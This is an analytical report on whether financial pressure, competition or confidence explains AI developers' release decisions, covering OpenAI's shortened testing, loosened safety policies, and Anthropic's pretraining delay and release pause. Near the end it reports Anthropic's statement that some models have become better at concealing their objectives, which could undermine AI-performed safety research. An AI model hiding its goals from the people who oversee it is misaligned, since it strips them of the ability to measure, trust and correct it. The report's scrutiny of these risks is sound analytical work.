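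The cost of lawsuits is not fixed in advance. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". If the states win large damages, every developer will have to expect a harmful release to cost more.

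An analyst can work out how large those costs must be. Waiting makes financial sense when the fall in the chance of an incident, multiplied by what the incident would cost the developer, is greater than the cost of the delay. For the $0.9 billion example:

| Six weeks of testing lowers the chance of an incident by | Incident must cost the developer more than |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $92 billion |
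| 5 percentage points | $18 billion |
| 10 percentage points | $9 billion |

If the extra testing prevents few incidents, only very large damages, or a loss of customers on the same scale, would justify the delay. If it prevents many, ordinary commercial caution may be enough. The calculation understates the benefit to society because it leaves out harm to people who can't sue or whose losses exceed what the developer can pay.

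Federal policy does little to restrain releases. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia and five large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

### How to tell pressure from competition or confidence

A quick release doesn't show that a developer needed the money, because the developer may have feared a rival, or tested the model and reasonably concluded that it was safe. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

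| Evidence | Financial pressure | Competition | Confidence in the model's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Cluster before quarter-ends, share sales and large payments | Follow rivals' releases | Follow the end of planned tests |
| Which developers test less | Those short of cash | Those losing ground | Those with less risky models |
| After raising a lot of money | Testing gets longer | Little change | Little change |
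| Internal documents | Discuss cash and sales targets | Discuss rivals | Show results that met limits set in advance |
| After release | More unexpected problems | More unexpected problems | Few unexpected problems |

Release dates are the easiest of these to check, but a few releases prove little. If four developers together made 24 major releases in a year, about seven would fall in the last four weeks of a quarter by chance, since those weeks cover 4/13 of the year. Twelve or more would fall there by chance about 4% of the time. Even a clear pattern might have an innocent explanation, such as quarterly engineering deadlines that have nothing to do with investors.

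Comparing developers is difficult too. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising profits, while OpenAI depends on investors, so OpenAI should face the most financial pressure. But the companies also differ in products, customers and safety staff. Comparing one developer before and after a large share sale avoids that problem. Anthropic's listing is a poor test, however, because it brought in cash, which should reduce the pressure, and began quarterly reporting, which should increase it.

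Data center delays might offer a better test, because they postpone Anthropic's payments to its main cloud suppliers for reasons unrelated to a model's safety or a rival's plans. If developers tested models for longer when payments were postponed, that would suggest they had been rushing because of the payments. But a delay also leaves a developer with less computing capacity to serve a new model to customers, so an analyst would need to study developers that could rent replacement chips.

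While losing money, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had earlier called them a last resort, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). In August the company said its advertising business was on track for $1 billion a year. The reversal suggests that financial needs can outweigh a stated preference. But advertisements don't carry the same risks as a dangerous model, so a company might give up a promise about advertising more easily than one about safety.

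The strongest evidence that financial commitments affected a release decision would come from documents written before it, showing when managers set the release date, which tests they had planned, whether they cut any, and why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports with external review and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. An outside reviewer could compare the date of a risk report with the date managers promised the model to investors or customers. If managers made that promise first and then shortened testing to keep it, commercial pressure would be the likely explanation. To show that the pressure was financial, the reviewer would also need to find that managers discussed cash, a share sale or a payment due, and not just a rival's next model.

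## What developers' release decisions show

Enough is public about eight decisions by three developers since April 2025 to compare them with the three explanations for a quick release: a need for money, fear of a rival, and confidence that the model is safe. In four of the decisions, the developer shortened tests or loosened safety commitments, while in the other four it gave up some speed, sales or capability.

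| Date | Decision | The company's finances at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives some testers only days with its newest models | Had just agreed to raise up to $40 billion; lost $20.92 billion from operations that year |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | The same |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows a security standard days before releasing Claude Opus 4 | Run-rate of about $3 billion |
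| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause training on its own | Had announced a $30 billion funding round 12 days earlier; run-rate of $14 billion |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations | Run-rate above $30 billion |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards | Operating profit of $974 million that quarter |
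| October 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training | Moonshot publishes far less about its finances than Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model and pauses general releases | About $131 billion on hand in October, plus roughly $68 billion from its listing; $70.7 billion due within a year |

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

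OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, the Financial Times reported, some staff and outside testers had only days to look for dangerous abilities in its newest models. Some had less than a week to test o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing. One of them, who had tested GPT-4, said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

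OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time on existing tests, but it helps less with abilities that nobody thought to test for, which people tend to find by using a model for weeks. OpenAI published results from the tests it ran on o3 but not a list of the tests it had planned, so outsiders can't tell whether it cut any.

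The timing is partly consistent with financial pressure. Two weeks before the report, investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank had agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI. Only $10 billion was due at first, and the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't change its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI was losing money, and most of the new funds were still to come. But no public evidence connects the funding to o3's release date.

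There is more direct evidence that OpenAI was responding to rivals. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, he told staff to delay advertising and several other projects so they could improve ChatGPT. A company acting mainly because it was short of cash would probably not delay a new source of revenue.

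The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over an earlier release, GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024. They allege that Altman moved the launch up to the day before a Google event, and that this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also note that OpenAI's valuation later rose from $86 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death and says it tested GPT-4o's handling of mental health before release.

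The complaint is one side's account, but it has some independent support. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's testers had to finish in a week, and that the company invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. If the reports are right, managers set the date before they had the test results, which points to commercial pressure. The date was close to Google's event, which suggests that the pressure came more from competition with Google than from a payment due.

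### Safety policies that make room for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities the company considers dangerous and what safeguards each requires. The April 15, 2025 version added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

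A reasonable safety argument for such a clause is that a company protects few people by withholding a dangerous ability that criminals can already get from a competitor. The argument is weaker when the company's model is better, cheaper or easier to use than the competitor's, because people who would not have bothered with the competitor's model may use it. The clause also gives a developer a reason to lower its standards whenever its most careless competitor does. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment at least lets outsiders see whether it uses the clause.

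Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, already had a similar provision. Anthropic then loosened the policy twice.

The first change came on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter level of its own rules. Those rules required protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic narrowed the requirement to exclude theft by some employees who already had access to systems handling the weights, and presented this as a minor update. The change may have corrected a standard that no company could meet, but the timing also suggests that Anthropic made it because it would otherwise have had to break the rule or delay the model.

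The second change was larger. In 2023 Anthropic had promised not to train more capable models unless its safety measures were adequate. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but he denied that Anthropic was giving in to market incentives. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and said it would consider delaying development if it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

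Anthropic loosened its policy 12 days after announcing a $30 billion round, which suggests that a shortage of cash wasn't the cause. Kaplan also cited rivals when explaining the change. Investors may still have influenced the decision, because those who had just valued the company at $380 billion expected it to stay at the frontier. This pressure continues after the money arrives, so comparing a company before and after a share sale can't rule it out.

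### Models held back or weakened

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Citing a leap in the model's ability to hack software, it gave access only to selected organizations, which were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gives that reason some support. It found that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

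Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

The cost-of-delay formula gives a rough estimate of the sales Anthropic gave up in those nine weeks. Its second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion. If a general release would have added 20%, and the selected organizations supplied 30% of that increase, the delay cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion in sales. That is more than its operating profit for the quarter, although serving the extra customers would also have cost money.

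The true cost may have been much smaller, because Anthropic was short of computing power and a delay costs less when chips are scarce. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company admits in its filing that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. The restriction also brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity for the model's abilities. Caution, scarce chips and marketing could each have led to the decision, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

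The safeguards that came with the general release may have continued to reduce Anthropic's sales. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention rules among the problems behind the company's weak third quarter. Developers commonly keep customers' requests for a time to look for misuse. If that is why Anthropic keeps the data, some customers bought less because of a safety measure.

Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would let people run the model without the developer's filters, so it removed cyberattack material from the training data instead. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

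Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model, and the finished model is still far better at hacking than the old one. The new model later led the open-weight models in Raschka's December comparison, so the removal doesn't seem to have hurt it much with ordinary users. Moonshot also had selfish reasons to act, since a free model with strong hacking skills could bring trouble from governments. A skilled user could probably restore some of the removed skill by training the model further.

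### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) appeared five weeks after Anthropic filed to go public and less than two weeks after its shares began trading. It announced a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. It also described three other restrictions. Each restriction delays something different, so the costs differ.

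| Measure | What it holds up | How long | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | About $1.6 billion, mostly in 2027, if the model adds 20% to revenue |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers | About $260 million a week on the same assumption |
| Limit on internal use | One frontier model, among Anthropic's own staff | Not announced | Slower work inside the company |
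| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research that makes later models more capable | 14 days, as an experiment | Slower research, but no lost sales |

Misuse classifiers are programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, such as an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic found that its classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models need. The cost estimates use Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

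News reports sometimes merged these measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the public release of an existing model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the essay in which the six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain. An analyst who relied on the CyberScoop headline would expect the lost sales in late 2026, months too early, and would miss the release pause, which has no end date.

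Amodei says Anthropic delayed the release because it needed better security for its model weights and better alignment, which is how reliably a model follows its users' intentions and human values. He says that no security incident or credible fear of one caused the delay. Anthropic could extend the delay beyond January if progress disappoints. It has already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

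A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes raised a less flattering explanation, asking whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have used its chips for the later stages of training anyway. In that case Anthropic would lose almost nothing over the six weeks. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement this public. A third, RogerDearnaley, pointed to the staff transfers as a real sacrifice that a natural gap in training wouldn't explain.

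Release dates will partly show how much harm the delay did. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. If the next generation arrives on about the same schedule as earlier ones, the delay probably did little harm. If it arrives noticeably later while rivals keep to their schedules, that would suggest the delay did real harm, but wouldn't prove it, because chip shortages or technical problems could also make it late.

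Anthropic was also under pressure from people who wanted it to slow down. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, so losing its reputation for responsibility would make hiring harder. He also used the essay to propose legislation, and a company asking for limits on its industry is more persuasive if it has already accepted some.

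Better security also has a commercial benefit, because a thief who copied the weights could run Anthropic's main product without paying for its development. The pretraining delay therefore partly protects future sales, and any careful business might make the same choice.

### What the delay cost and what it bought

Anthropic could easily afford to wait. The estimated $1.6 billion is less than 1% of the roughly $200 billion total of its cash on hand in October and the money it then raised from its listing. Because Anthropic had plenty of cash, the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if it were struggling to pay its suppliers.

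The order of events fits the prediction that a developer under financial pressure becomes more careful after it raises money. But Amodei dates the pretraining delay only to November, so managers may have decided on it before the money arrived. Anthropic also introduced Fable 5.2 on November 9, ten days before trading began, as a company eager to impress investors would. Competition could explain that date just as well, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days. Because Anthropic had a new model on sale, it also gave up less by holding back the next one.

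Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At the $1.5 trillion valuation from the listing, that rise is worth about $105 billion, more than 60 times the estimated cost of the delay. Investors may have thought that the delay meant the model was powerful, or that it lowered the risk of an expensive incident. Rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption also spread that weekend, so the rise can't be credited to the delay alone. Still, it shows that a developer can announce a cautious decision without an immediate fall in its share price, at least when it is ahead.

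Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the model of the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works.

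Delaying one training run by six weeks sets Anthropic's overall progress back by an estimated few days because its other research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods with smaller experiments and existing models, then use those improvements when pretraining begins. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Even so, at $1.6 billion, Anthropic would be paying more than $500 million for each day its progress is delayed.

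That figure is a misleading measure of the whole decision, because Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve its security and alignment first. If the six weeks stop somebody from stealing the weights, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. But outsiders can't tell whether it prevented a theft, and Anthropic hasn't published a test that would show how much safer the next model will be.

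Lifland expects waiting periods to do more, because each new model helps to build the next one and the delays accumulate.

| Waiting period before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

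The numbers are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The first row is what Anthropic has agreed to try, and the second is Amodei's proposal for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", so its effect will depend on how Anthropic interprets that phrase.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. If it takes many years, as Lifland believes, a delay of weeks at one company makes little difference.

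### Where money appears in the record

Mills reports that Anthropic says in its filing that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The 14-day wait slows that work, so if Anthropic keeps to it while a rival is catching up, the wait may show more about the company's caution than the release pause does.

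Mills reports that Anthropic also warned that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, speed up debt repayments and threaten access to computing. A developer close to missing such obligations could lose much more from a slow quarter than the cost-of-delay formula implies.

Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. Some models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". Longer testing before a release would then provide less assurance than it used to, and developers would be more tempted to cut it short.

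Risk factors are weak evidence about any particular decision, because companies list everything that might go wrong partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. Anthropic's risk factors, which run to about 94 pages, show that its managers know the conflict exists, but not that they have ever resolved it in favor of revenue. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that the new pressure for profits will test the company's commitments, but that concerns decisions the company has yet to make.

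Executives' statements need similar care. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. The restricted release of Mythos Preview supports this claim, although he has an obvious interest in making it. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was well placed to know, but he was describing a culture and did not name a test that OpenAI skipped to make money.

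Court documents have revealed personal financial motives, but not behind a release decision. Filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI include a 2017 journal entry in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. He was thinking about the company's legal structure, five years before ChatGPT's release. The wrongful-death and state lawsuits against OpenAI are more likely to produce documents about release decisions, because the plaintiffs need to know who set launch dates and what testers had told them.

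### Decisions that outsiders never see

Eight decisions are too few to measure the effect of financial pressure. Suppose developers with plenty of cash cut testing short for 30% of their releases, and developers short of cash did so for 50%. An analyst would need about 93 releases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At 24 major releases a year, collecting them would take nearly eight years, even if the releases were split evenly between the two groups.

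The sample is also biased, because developers announce the delays that make them look responsible, while hasty decisions usually become public only through leaks or lawsuits. Comparing the number of announced delays with the number of leaked shortcuts would therefore mostly measure publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic appear most often above partly because they have many former employees who speak publicly. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear, which could mean that they made fewer questionable decisions or that fewer people talked about them.

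Many important decisions leave no public trace. A manager might drop a test that was running late, set a pass mark after seeing the score, or choose not to investigate an odd result. A team might hold back a model for three weeks or abandon one that behaved badly. Outsiders would see at most a release date.

Internal use is especially hard to track because a developer's staff can work with a model for months before customers hear of it. The public knows that Anthropic limited one model's internal use only because Amodei chose to mention it, and he did not say which model or how long the limit lasted.

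CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators may soon be able to compare the planned tests with the promised release dates, if Anthropic also lets them see its discussions of cash and sales and publish what they find.
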